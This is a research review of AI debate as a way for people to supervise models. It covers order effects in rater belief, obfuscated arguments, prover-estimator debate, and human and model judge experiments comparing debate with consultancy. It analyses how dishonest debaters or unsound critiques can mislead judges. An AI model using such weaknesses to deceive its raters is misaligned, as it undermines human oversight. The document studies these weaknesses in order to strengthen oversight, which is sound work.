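Belief runs from 0 to 1. The strength of the new evidence, s, runs from −1 for the strongest attack to 1 for the strongest support. People measure that strength against a reference point, R, which is 0 in the basic version. The weight w equals the old belief for an attack and 1 minus the old belief for support, so a strong belief falls a lot after an attack and rises only a little after support. The full model also multiplies the weight by the person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence, but the calculations here set both sensitivities to 1.

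Suppose a rater is 80 percent confident that an answer is right, and reads a critique and a defence that seem equally strong, at −0.5 and 0.5.

| Order | Start | After the first message | After the second message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then defence | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Defence, then critique | 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

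After reading the same two messages, the rater ends up fairly confident in one order and doubtful in the other. This advantage for the later message is a recency effect. Its size, 0.25 here, is the strength of the critique multiplied by the strength of the defence, whatever the rater's starting belief. The model therefore predicts that order will matter most when both sides seem to argue well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency effects that grew as the conflicting evidence moved further apart in value.

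*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) explains that someone who starts from a single set of probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule reaches the same belief whatever order the information arrives in. A rebuttal can still move such a rater a long way. Suppose the rater puts the probability that an answer is right at 0.4 before the rebuttal, or odds of 2 to 3. If right answers receive a reply this convincing three times as often as wrong ones do, the odds become 6 to 3, a probability of 0.67. If both receive such replies equally often, the probability should stay at 0.4. A large recovery is therefore justified when convincing replies are much rarer for wrong answers than for right ones.

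The adjustment model also implies that a rebuttal could undo the benefit of a sound critique. Suppose an unsound critique lowers a rater's belief in a right answer from 0.8 to 0.4, and a stronger, sound critique lowers belief in a wrong answer from 0.8 to 0.2. If both answers then receive a rebuttal of strength 0.5, the beliefs rise to 0.7 and 0.6. The wrong answer gains 0.4 and the right one only 0.3, because a lower belief has more room to rise. For the right answer to gain more, its rebuttal would have to seem over a third stronger than the wrong answer's. If raters behave like this, a small truth advantage won't be enough for ABA to beat AB.

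### When the first speaker gains instead

The prediction reverses if raters lose interest. Suppose the second message in the example above carries half its normal weight because the rater is tired or skimming. The critique-first order then ends at 0.55 and the defence-first order at 0.675, so the earlier message has the advantage (a primacy effect). The switch happens once the second message carries less than two-thirds of its normal weight. Two messages on the same side, such as two critiques, should have the same combined effect in either order.

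Hogarth and Einhorn also distinguish people who revise their belief after every message from people who form one judgement at the end. When the material is short and simple, people who judge once at the end tend to favour what came first, because they form an initial impression and then adjust it once for everything else. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* describes the model and adds that the length and complexity of the evidence also influence the result.

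The model predicts recency when raters revise their belief step by step, as they do in an experiment that collects three verdicts. Such an experiment could therefore produce a last-speaker effect that would not appear in ordinary labelling work, where raters give one verdict. But even those raters might favour the answer in ABA, because its author speaks both first and last. In AB the author speaks first and the critic last, so primacy and recency have opposite effects.

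Raters may also hold a weak reply against the defender. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, studied how people's confidence changes after they hear two sides of a dispute. In their version of the model, people can expect a minimum strength of support from each speaker, and weaker support counts as evidence against that speaker's side. If the critique has left belief at 0.4 and the rater expects a strength of at least 0.3, a true but clumsy rebuttal of strength 0.2 lowers belief to 0.36. By the same reasoning, a weak critique may increase confidence in the answer. This version predicts that some correct answers would do better with no defence (AB) than with a poor one (ABA).

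### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes even a skilled and honest defender has no good rebuttal. An obfuscated argument contains a mistake that neither side can locate with reasonable effort, even if both know it is there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. A quick test can show that a very large number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding those factors can be very difficult. The security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

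Suppose a model correctly answers that such a number is composite. A critic could divide all the possible factors into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the defender would have to factor the number to say which. The defender can still cite the quick test, and a rater who trusts it will conclude that the critique is wrong somewhere, but many disputes have no such test.

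*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recounts that Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in that line of work. In their original approach, Irving and colleagues had treated one side's failure to refute an argument as good evidence for it. That inference fails when a false argument can be as hard to refute as a true one.

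In a rebuttal round, an honest defender can reply to an obfuscated critique by saying that one of its steps must be wrong, but can't say which. A dishonest defender can say the same about a long, sound critique. Spot checks barely help the rater tell the two cases apart. If an unsound critique has one mistake in 100 steps, a rater who checks one step at random will find the mistake one time in 100, and will otherwise see a correct step, just as in a sound critique. The theory therefore predicts no improvement from AB to ABA in such cases, however carefully the rater reads.

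More capable models may run into this problem more often. An AI may reach a correct answer through a fairly short computation that another AI could check but a person could not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that breaking this computation into steps a person can judge may make it too long for the AI to write out. An honest defender could then know why the critique is wrong but be unable to show the rater.

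In a 2024 protocol, Brown-Cohen and co-workers avoided obfuscation by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person can judge. For a computer program, that means documenting how and why every part works, so the text already answers any plausible critique. A separate rebuttal would add little, but the debaters would lose the main benefit of debate, which is having to explain only the disputed part.

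### Making the defender challenge the critic's doubts

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, still focuses on the disputed part but no longer requires the critic to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits the case for the answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it into smaller subclaims for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's errors and loses points when she is wrong.

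Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and Alice gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains low in this way, using computing effort comparable to Alice's.

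An honest Alice can win too, but only with what they call a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's is at most ε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims don't make the conclusion very doubtful. In their example, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a proof in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps. With 20 steps and a 1 percent doubt about each, the doubt about the conclusion could reach 20 percent.

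Stability also determines how strongly the protocol rewards honesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest prover's expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. For a 1,024-step proof that the prover repeatedly splits in half, ρ is 2 and d is 10, which gives 1/2,048. Real raters' errors could easily hide a signal that small. Three of the co-authors also found a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

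Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some correct but delicate arguments will lose, because their protocol cannot distinguish them from false arguments of the same form. A rating scheme could make the same tradeoff by keeping an answer rejected unless the defender shows that a specific doubt is mistaken. Raters would then go back to accepting wrong answers less often, but some right answers would stay rejected because of an unsound critique. If raters instead accepted the answer unless the critic could name the faulty step, they would accept more right answers after the rebuttal, but also more wrong ones. A developer who agrees with Elasky and colleagues that accepting a wrong answer is the worse error should require the defender to show that the doubt is mistaken.

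## Adding a counter-argument round for human judges

Two experiments from 2022 tested whether people answer hard questions more accurately after reading arguments for opposing answers. Raters read one argument for each side in the first experiment, and also a critique of each argument in the second. Neither experiment found a benefit. Professional writers wrote all the arguments, because the researchers wanted to know whether this kind of help works before training models to provide it.

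### One argument for each side

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took the material for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* from a draft of QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Most of the passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The team cut each question from four options to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A wrong option counted as tempting if people with limited reading time had often chosen it, or if most readers of the whole passage considered it the best distractor.

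The team hired 14 writers through Upwork, a freelancing platform. The writers read each passage in full, argued for an assigned option in at most 500 characters, and attached one to three short extracts from the text, called snippets. They earned 10 cents each time a rater chose a correct option they had defended and 50 cents each time a rater chose a wrong one they had defended, because wrong options are harder to defend.

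The raters were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked, but then had 90 seconds with the passage. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer. Each rater alternated among three versions of the task: the passage alone, the passage with snippets, and the passage with snippets and both arguments. No rater saw the same question twice.

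| Who found the wrong option tempting | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% correct | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers of the whole passage | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets helped, but adding the arguments removed part of the gain in every row. The team concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. The pattern resembles the later Google DeepMind result, in which quoted evidence improved raters' accuracy more than the same evidence presented with a verdict and an argument for it.

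Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the result. In a pilot, the team tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the longer limits mainly helped people who had no arguments to read. Distrust may explain some of it. Of 91 raters who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. But raters who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them. Each extra ten words in an argument also raised the chance that raters chose the option it supported by about 1.2 percentage points. Arguments for correct and wrong options were about equally long, so this preference for length can't have helped raters choose correctly.

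Parrish and colleagues suspected another cause. The two writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws. The researchers suggested that debate might need an added round of counter-arguments, and set out to test one.

### Adding a critique of each argument

For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues kept the passages, questions and opening arguments and hired writers to attack the arguments. The paper's main text lists ten writers and its appendix lists twelve. The instructions told the writers to respond to the argument itself, not just make a new case for the other option. When writers argued for the correct option, they earned 20 cents for each rater who chose it. When they argued for the wrong option, they earned 75 cents for each rater who chose it or abstained.

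One question is about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the correct answer includes quotes of the ship's remarks about its masters and the point that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument is that this is deceptive and that the masters are probably bounty hunters because they used the ship as a trap. The counter-argument to the wrong answer is again that no bounty hunters appear in the story.

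The team chose its raters more carefully this time. It hired 32 of 144 Upwork applicants for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best once they could see the passage. In the main experiment, these raters gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes with the passage for each. In a comparison condition, they also gave two verdicts, but with the passage and snippets and no arguments.

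Raters answered on a seven-point slider with abstention in the middle. At first, a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. The team had chosen these amounts so that raters should abstain unless they were at least 60 percent sure. Raters were more confident than the team expected, and several explained that they disliked seeming indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. The team then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents, cut the reward for a confident right answer to 45 cents, and told raters that abstaining was now better unless they were at least 75 percent sure.

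The arrows in the table run from the first verdict to the second.

| What raters saw with the passage | Incentive to abstain | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | Weak | 74.8% → 74.8% | 17.1% → 17.5% | 8.0% → 7.7% |
| Snippets and arguments | Weak | 72.8% → 72.2% | 20.4% → 20.7% | 6.8% → 7.1% |
| Snippets only | Strong | 63.3% → 66.7% | 13.7% → 13.7% | 23.0% → 19.6% |
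| Snippets and arguments | Strong | 60.6% → 64.7% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 26.1% → 22.0% |

Without the snippets-only rows, the last row would look like a modest success for the counter-arguments, because correct answers rose by 4.1 points. But raters who saw no counter-arguments improved by 3.4 points over the same interval. Both groups had more time with the passage and another chance to commit themselves. The counter-arguments can take credit only for the difference between the two changes:

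- **Weak incentive:** (72.2 − 72.8) − (74.8 − 74.8) = −0.6 points
- **Strong incentive:** (64.7 − 60.6) − (66.7 − 63.3) = +0.7 points

Under the strong incentive, the drop in abstentions accounts for the whole rise in correct answers, as the share of wrong answers stayed the same. Among raters who chose an option, accuracy rose from 82.0 to 82.9 percent with arguments and from 82.2 to 83.0 percent without them.

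The team also introduced the stronger incentive partway through, after the raters had gained practice and feedback, so the comparison between weak and strong incentives is less well controlled than the comparison between raters with and without arguments. Under the weak incentive, raters with arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the effect is real, it would matter to a developer who trained a model on the ratings.

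### An added critique, not a rebuttal

The second round consisted of attacks on each opening argument, and nobody answered those attacks. In the notation of Kenton and colleagues, the experiment resembles a move from A to AB for two competing answers at once. A rebuttal round would move from AB to ABA. The two-turn experiment therefore provides evidence about adding critiques, but little about whether a defender can undo the damage from an unsound critique.

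In the alien ship example, the writer who defended the correct answer is accused of deception in the counter-argument and has no chance to reply that setting a trap doesn't make someone a bounty hunter. The attack on the wrong answer contains a fact that also refutes this accusation, but raters have to make that connection themselves.

The lack of a reply may have affected the counter-arguments themselves. Michael and colleagues later found an advantage for debate over consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where debates continued until the rater chose to stop. They suggest that debaters who may have to defend their claims have more reason to avoid false ones. The writers in 2022 knew that a misleading counter-argument would go unanswered. If Michael and colleagues are right, the prospect of a rebuttal could make critics more honest, and an experiment that adds replies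 to existing critiques would miss that benefit.

The two-turn experiment can't reveal a last-speaker effect either, because both sides received a counter-argument in the same round. If raters tend to believe whatever they read last, the effects of the two counter-arguments could cancel out, leaving the average the same as if raters had ignored both.

The published totals also don't show how many individuals changed their minds. The 0.6-point fall under the weak incentive could be the net result of many switches in each direction, which would mean that counter-arguments overturn good verdicts about as often as they correct bad ones.

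### What the null result can exclude

Parrish and colleagues found that neither the arguments nor the second verdict nor the incentive significantly affected accuracy when abstentions were excluded. They used a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each person's results across conditions. When they analysed the full confidence scale, only the incentive had an effect, with F(1, 12) = 13.2. The 12 is normally one less than the number of people in this kind of design, so the analysis probably used 13 of the 16 raters.

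Thirteen people give a rough estimate at best. If the effect of the counter-arguments varied between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an assumed figure), the 95 percent margin of error would be

2.18 × 10 / √13 ≈ 6 points.

Both measured differences would then be compatible with a true benefit of 5 points or a true harm of 5 points, but hard to reconcile with a benefit of 10 points. Counter-arguments are therefore unlikely to have greatly improved these raters' performance, but they could still have an effect large enough to matter to a developer collecting thousands of ratings.

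The selection of raters also limits the result. The team kept those who had answered best with the passage open, which probably favoured good readers who could find the evidence themselves and so had less need of a debate. Raters also had five minutes with the text, so they could check a claim instead of deciding whom to believe. Michael and colleagues suspect that raters learned more from skimming the passage than from the arguments. In their own experiment, raters saw only the extracts that debaters quoted, and could ask the debaters questions. The result was positive, but the researchers changed the length of the debate, the access to the text and the rater's role all at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

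Poor writing is a less convincing explanation. Team members reread four passages and scored the arguments from 1 to 10 based on whether they could think of better ones.

| | Supporting the correct answer | Supporting the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening arguments | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-arguments | 7.9 | 7.1 |

They also judged that 90 percent of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85 percent of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the argument they attacked, so raters did see real criticism. The honest side's lead grew from 0.3 to 0.8 points in the second round, as expected if lies are harder to defend than to refute. However, two people scoring the same text typically differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points. A high score for a misleading argument also meant only that the reviewers couldn't think of a much better one, not that they found it persuasive.

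Some of the questions may have been unsuitable. Where the story stated the relevant facts, writers defending the wrong answer had to lie or quote out of context, and were at a clear disadvantage. But other questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one of which was only somewhat better. Parrish and colleagues think these questions made reading comprehension especially difficult for debate. An unsound critique of the better answer is hard to recognise when the other answer is nearly as good, and someone writing a rebuttal would have little evidence to cite.

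### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment with human raters appears to have compared judgments with and without a defender's reply while keeping the answer and the critique the same. Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) varied the number of turns with model judges, but people may respond to a reply differently.

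The later human studies vary something other than the counter-argument round. Carro and colleagues found that people became more accurate after a debate, but every debate gave each side three turns, so the results don't isolate the effect of the replies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy, which has no opponent. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), raters knew that the model was usually right. Showing them arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but none of the tested methods had an overall advantage.

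The closest substitute is a further stage of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which annotators read the solutions, the critiques, and two assessments of the critiques. An assessment can partly serve as a rebuttal by explaining that a critique is mistaken. People wrote the earlier material for the first two tasks below, and language models wrote it for the other four.

| Task and source of the material | Correct with solutions and critiques | Correct with assessments added |
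|---|---|---|
| English reading, people | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| School mathematics, people | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English, smaller model | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Harder English, larger model | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell in three. The percentages correspond to 64 questions per task, so each change was between one and five questions. The net gain was only five correct answers out of 384. The extra round helped in both tasks where people wrote it, but in only one of the four where models did. This might mean the models were poor at assessing critiques, a weakness Wen and colleagues also found when models worked without people, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

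Even a clear gain here would have been only indirect evidence for rebuttal rounds. The people and models who assessed the critiques could side with either critique or reject both, but a defender has a reason to dismiss even sound critiques. Relapses are therefore likely to be more common in a real rebuttal round.

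## Multi-round debates with human judges

In four later experiments, each side could answer the other over several rounds before a person decided. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. Khan and colleagues repeated this with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Carro and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also asked judges for a verdict before the debate.

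All four experiments compared debate with consultancy, where the adviser had to defend a wrong answer about half the time. In each, people were roughly 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | People | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
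| Judges | Drawn from 19 participants | 21 | 68 | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy |
| Subject | Science fiction stories | Science fiction stories | COVID-19 claims | Science and technology |
| Rounds of debate | Judge's choice, 2.7 on average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Could judges question the debaters? | Yes | In one of two versions | Yes | No |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 74% | 78% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
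| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 88% | 70.1% | 57.6% |

The evidence for the gap is stronger in some experiments than in others. Michael and colleagues' result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04), and is about as strong after adjusting for differences between judges. For Khan and colleagues, the p-value was 0.001 when judges only read a transcript and 0.048 when they took part. For Carro and colleagues, the 9-point gap between the two final figures has a margin of error of about 15 points.

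These results look better than those of Parrish and colleagues, but some of these debates contained little rebuttal.

### When the first rebuttal arrives

In the debates of Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, both sides wrote simultaneously in every round. Each side made its own case in round one, could first attack the other's case in round two, and could answer the other's attacks only in round three, the last round. Each side therefore had at most one rebuttal, as in ABA, and any new objection in round three went unanswered. Neither side spoke last, so neither could benefit from a last-speaker effect.

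Michael and colleagues used simultaneous turns only for the opening statements. They wanted to keep the first speaker from framing the debate and a dishonest debater from building a story around the honest one's case. After that, debater A wrote first and debater B answered. B could reply to A's criticism in round two, but A had to wait until round three to reply to B's. Since the average debate lasted 2.7 rounds, some debates must have ended before A could rebut anything.

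B also spoke last in every round after the first. The team assigned the answers to A and B at random, so an advantage for B would not have favoured the truth overall, but it could have caused mistakes in individual debates. The main results combine both positions, which would hide such an effect. Rahman and colleagues say their debaters argued simultaneously but also list the turns as debater A, debater B, judge, so it is unclear whether B could read A's latest argument before responding.

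### Judges who stop too soon

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when a debate was over. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, and then either stopped or continued at a small cost. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stayed at 50 percent and stopped at once would score −1. The cost of continuing was low enough that a judge who was 90 percent sure would gain from another round even if it raised that confidence by only two points.

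Judges still tended to stop early. The published percentages imply that the judge chose the wrong answer in 24 debates. In six, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side had answered the other. In another two, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the switch. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations.

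The extra round might help, but these eight cases don't establish that. The error analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the 130 correct verdicts also came after a single round. If a quarter of them did, early stopping would be no more common among wrong verdicts than among correct ones. Comparing short debates with long ones wouldn't establish whether the extra round helps either, because judges probably asked for more rounds on difficult questions.

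One published transcript shows how a reply can rescue a correct answer. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans.

| | Judge's probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before the debate | 50% |
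| After the opening statements | 30% |
| After the second round | 60% |
| After the third round | 99% |

The judge first leaned towards the wrong answer partly because of a reading mistake. The honest debater had quoted a passage about a cache of arms, but the judge thought the quotation didn't mention arms. The debater pointed to the passage, and the judge admitted the error. In the third round, the debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge then noted that the other side had not disputed any of this evidence. The honest debater was A, so the losing side had the last word in the second and third rounds.

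Michael and colleagues chose this transcript because it was interesting, so it can't show how often such recoveries happen. Their records could show this, because judges gave a probability at every turn. The team used all these probabilities to check whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy, but reported accuracy only for final verdicts. Counting the judges who favoured the correct answer, abandoned it and then returned to it would approximate a restoration rate. It would only approximate one because judges started between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates, and in those debates they had no real opinion of the answer for a critique to overturn.

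### Judges who began right and judges who began wrong

The other two experiments with recorded first verdicts allow a more direct comparison. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. In each session, a judge decided whether a claim was true, took part in a debate or a consultancy, and decided again. The claims came from a set of 121, and experts had checked them against scientific papers. (The team also used claims about climate change, but only with model judges.)

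Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0 percent of the claims correctly, only slightly less than the 64.2 percent for people with mainstream views. Someone who distrusts the scientific consensus on COVID-19 in general may still judge a particular claim about cloth masks correctly. Comparing the two belief groups is therefore not the same as comparing judges who started out right with those who started out wrong.

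Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and the fastest supercomputers. Each participant judged one question, read three rounds of debate with at most 100 words per turn, and judged the question again. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single adviser instead.

Both papers give enough figures to work out how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

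| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Began right, ended wrong** | | |
| Rahman and colleagues | 85 of 275 (31%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Carro and colleagues | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| **Began wrong, ended right** | | |
| Rahman and colleagues | 79 of 173 (46%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
| Carro and colleagues | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from leading fewer judges away from a correct verdict, not from correcting a larger share of mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern at each level of initial confidence. Among judges who began right but unsure, 12 percent ended wrong after a debate, compared with 41 percent after a consultancy. Among those who began right and confident, the figures were 13 and 27 percent. The difference in how often judges corrected a mistake was not statistically significant at any confidence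 level.

Carro and colleagues' main result calls for some caution because accuracy in the debate group began at 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement than for decline. The team had balanced each condition by general belief. For example, about half of the judges of questions on supersonic flight believed that no reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. But judges with false general beliefs started out right on only 20 percent of the specific questions in the debate group, compared with 37.5 percent in the consultancy group.

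Two more groups read debates of the same kind and judged them alone before discussing them with others. Their results from before the discussion are effectively repeats of the debate condition.

| Group | People | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Later discussed it with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
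| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The combined gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the headline result. Across the three groups, 25 of the 157 people who were right before the debate were wrong after it (16 percent), and 58 of the 167 who were wrong before it were right after it (35 percent). The 16 percent is close to the 15 percent calculated from Rahman and colleagues' figures for COVID-19 claims.

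### What a defender adds to an attack

The consultancies of Rahman and colleagues also allow a rough comparison between a critique that nobody answers and one made with a defender present. The team assigned each consultant's position at random, so some consultants agreed with the judge's first verdict and others opposed it. A consultant who opposed a correct verdict resembled a critic with an unsound critique, and one who opposed a wrong verdict resembled a critic with a sound critique. In a debate, the judge heard both the opposition and someone defending the first verdict.

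| What the judge heard | Kept a right first verdict | Kept a wrong first verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser who agreed | 90% of 135 | 81% of 90 | 9 points |
| One adviser who disagreed | 49% of 140 | 25% of 83 | 24 points |
| Both sides, in a debate | 85% of 283 | 55% of 165 | 30 points |

With only an opponent, half of the judges who began with the right verdict gave it up. With a defender as well, only 15 percent did. But the defender also helped wrong verdicts survive, which weakens the case for letting someone defend an answer. The share of judges who kept a right verdict rose by 36 percentage points, and the share who kept a wrong one rose by 30.

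These increases correspond to g and h, the changes in acceptance of right and wrong answers. They differ by about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and the true margin is probably wider because each person judged several claims. So the defender mainly helped judges stick to their first judgments. It may also have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but the difference is too small to show it.

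Even so, judges were right 70.1 percent of the time after a debate, against 58.7 percent after hearing only an opposing consultant. Most of that 11-point gain arose because 63 percent of first verdicts were right. If only half had been right, and judges had changed their verdicts at the same rates, debate would have led by about 3 points. A defender could still help a developer whose raters usually start out right, but mostly by protecting their first impressions.

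The comparison has several weaknesses. The defender in a debate made an opening case as well as replying, so the 36 and 30 points are not the effect of rebuttals alone. Consultants had three rounds to answer the judge's questions, which a critic in AB would not have. Because nobody recorded a verdict partway through, the 85 percent includes both people who never wavered, which is warranted resistance, and people who wavered and came back, who alone would count as restorations. The 55 percent who kept a wrong verdict may likewise include relapses.

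### Confidence, voting and discussion

Consultancy can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after a consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. A developer who keeps only confident ratings would therefore do better with debate. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the verdicts remained, and 94 percent of those were right. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, a cut-off of 75 raised accuracy from 61 to 74 percent, so about a quarter of the confident verdicts were still wrong.

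A developer could also combine several verdicts. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate without seeing each other's verdicts. A majority vote was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the post-debate figure to 65.3 percent, the highest in the human experiments, but that is only two more groups than the simple majority vote got right.

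The improvement after voting is about what simple probability predicts. If three people are each right with probability p and make mistakes independently, at least two of them are right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

With p = 0.586, the combined accuracy after reading a debate, this gives 63 percent. Voting helps because individual accuracy was above 50 percent. If a false but convincing rebuttal fooled most raters, voting would make the wrong verdict more likely, and adding raters would make it more likely still.

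Discussing the debate did not have the same effect. It made judges more confident without making them noticeably more accurate. Among the 127 people who had a short group discussion, accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, a net loss of one correct verdict. Among the 105 who discussed the question with two language models, it went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, a net gain of three. Confidence rose by about 5 points in both cases. These discussions gave judges another round of argument, but it came from other judges or from models outside the debate, not from the original debaters.

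### When models judge the same debates

Carro and colleagues also showed each of their debates to language models in both orders. They conclude that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not. The results below are for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, all three groups | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
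| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. The other models were often right before they read anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. That makes them hard to compare with people, who began near 50 percent.

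Claude Sonnet 4 started with 162 items right and 28 wrong, an accuracy of 85.3 percent. After the debates, it switched to a wrong answer on 17 of the 162 (10 percent, compared with 16 percent for people) and corrected 5 of the 28 (18 percent, compared with 35 percent for people). A judge that started at the same accuracy but switched at the human rates would fall to about 77 percent, so Claude's lower score after the debates doesn't by itself show that it judges debates worse than people do. The human rates might not hold for someone who already knew most of the answers, but the example shows how much a change in accuracy depends on where a judge starts.

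Gemma's result is harder to explain away. The human rates would have taken it from 72 to 70 percent, and it dropped to 47.5.

Carro and colleagues also told the models to take either a true or a false view of each general topic, to bring their starting accuracy closer to that of people. With these instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and of GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 percent, gains similar to those of human judges. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. The models were told to hold a view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and some may have given more weight to the first instruction. The contrast with human judges therefore holds for some models, but the experiment doesn't show that it holds for models in general.

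### Which part of a debate helps

A judge in a debate gets an opposing case, selected evidence, replies and sometimes answers to questions, and the debaters know that an opponent will check what they write. Comparing debate with consultancy measures the combined effect of these features. The four experiments differ enough from one another to rule out some of the simpler explanations.

Judges don't seem to need to question the debaters. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which judges could ask questions after each round with debates in which they could only read the finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate either way, which surprised the team, because questions should let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Michael and colleagues had kept questions in their design after a pilot without them left judges with basic confusions. Their debaters were people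 who decided for themselves what to explain, so the need for questions may depend on how clearly the debaters write.

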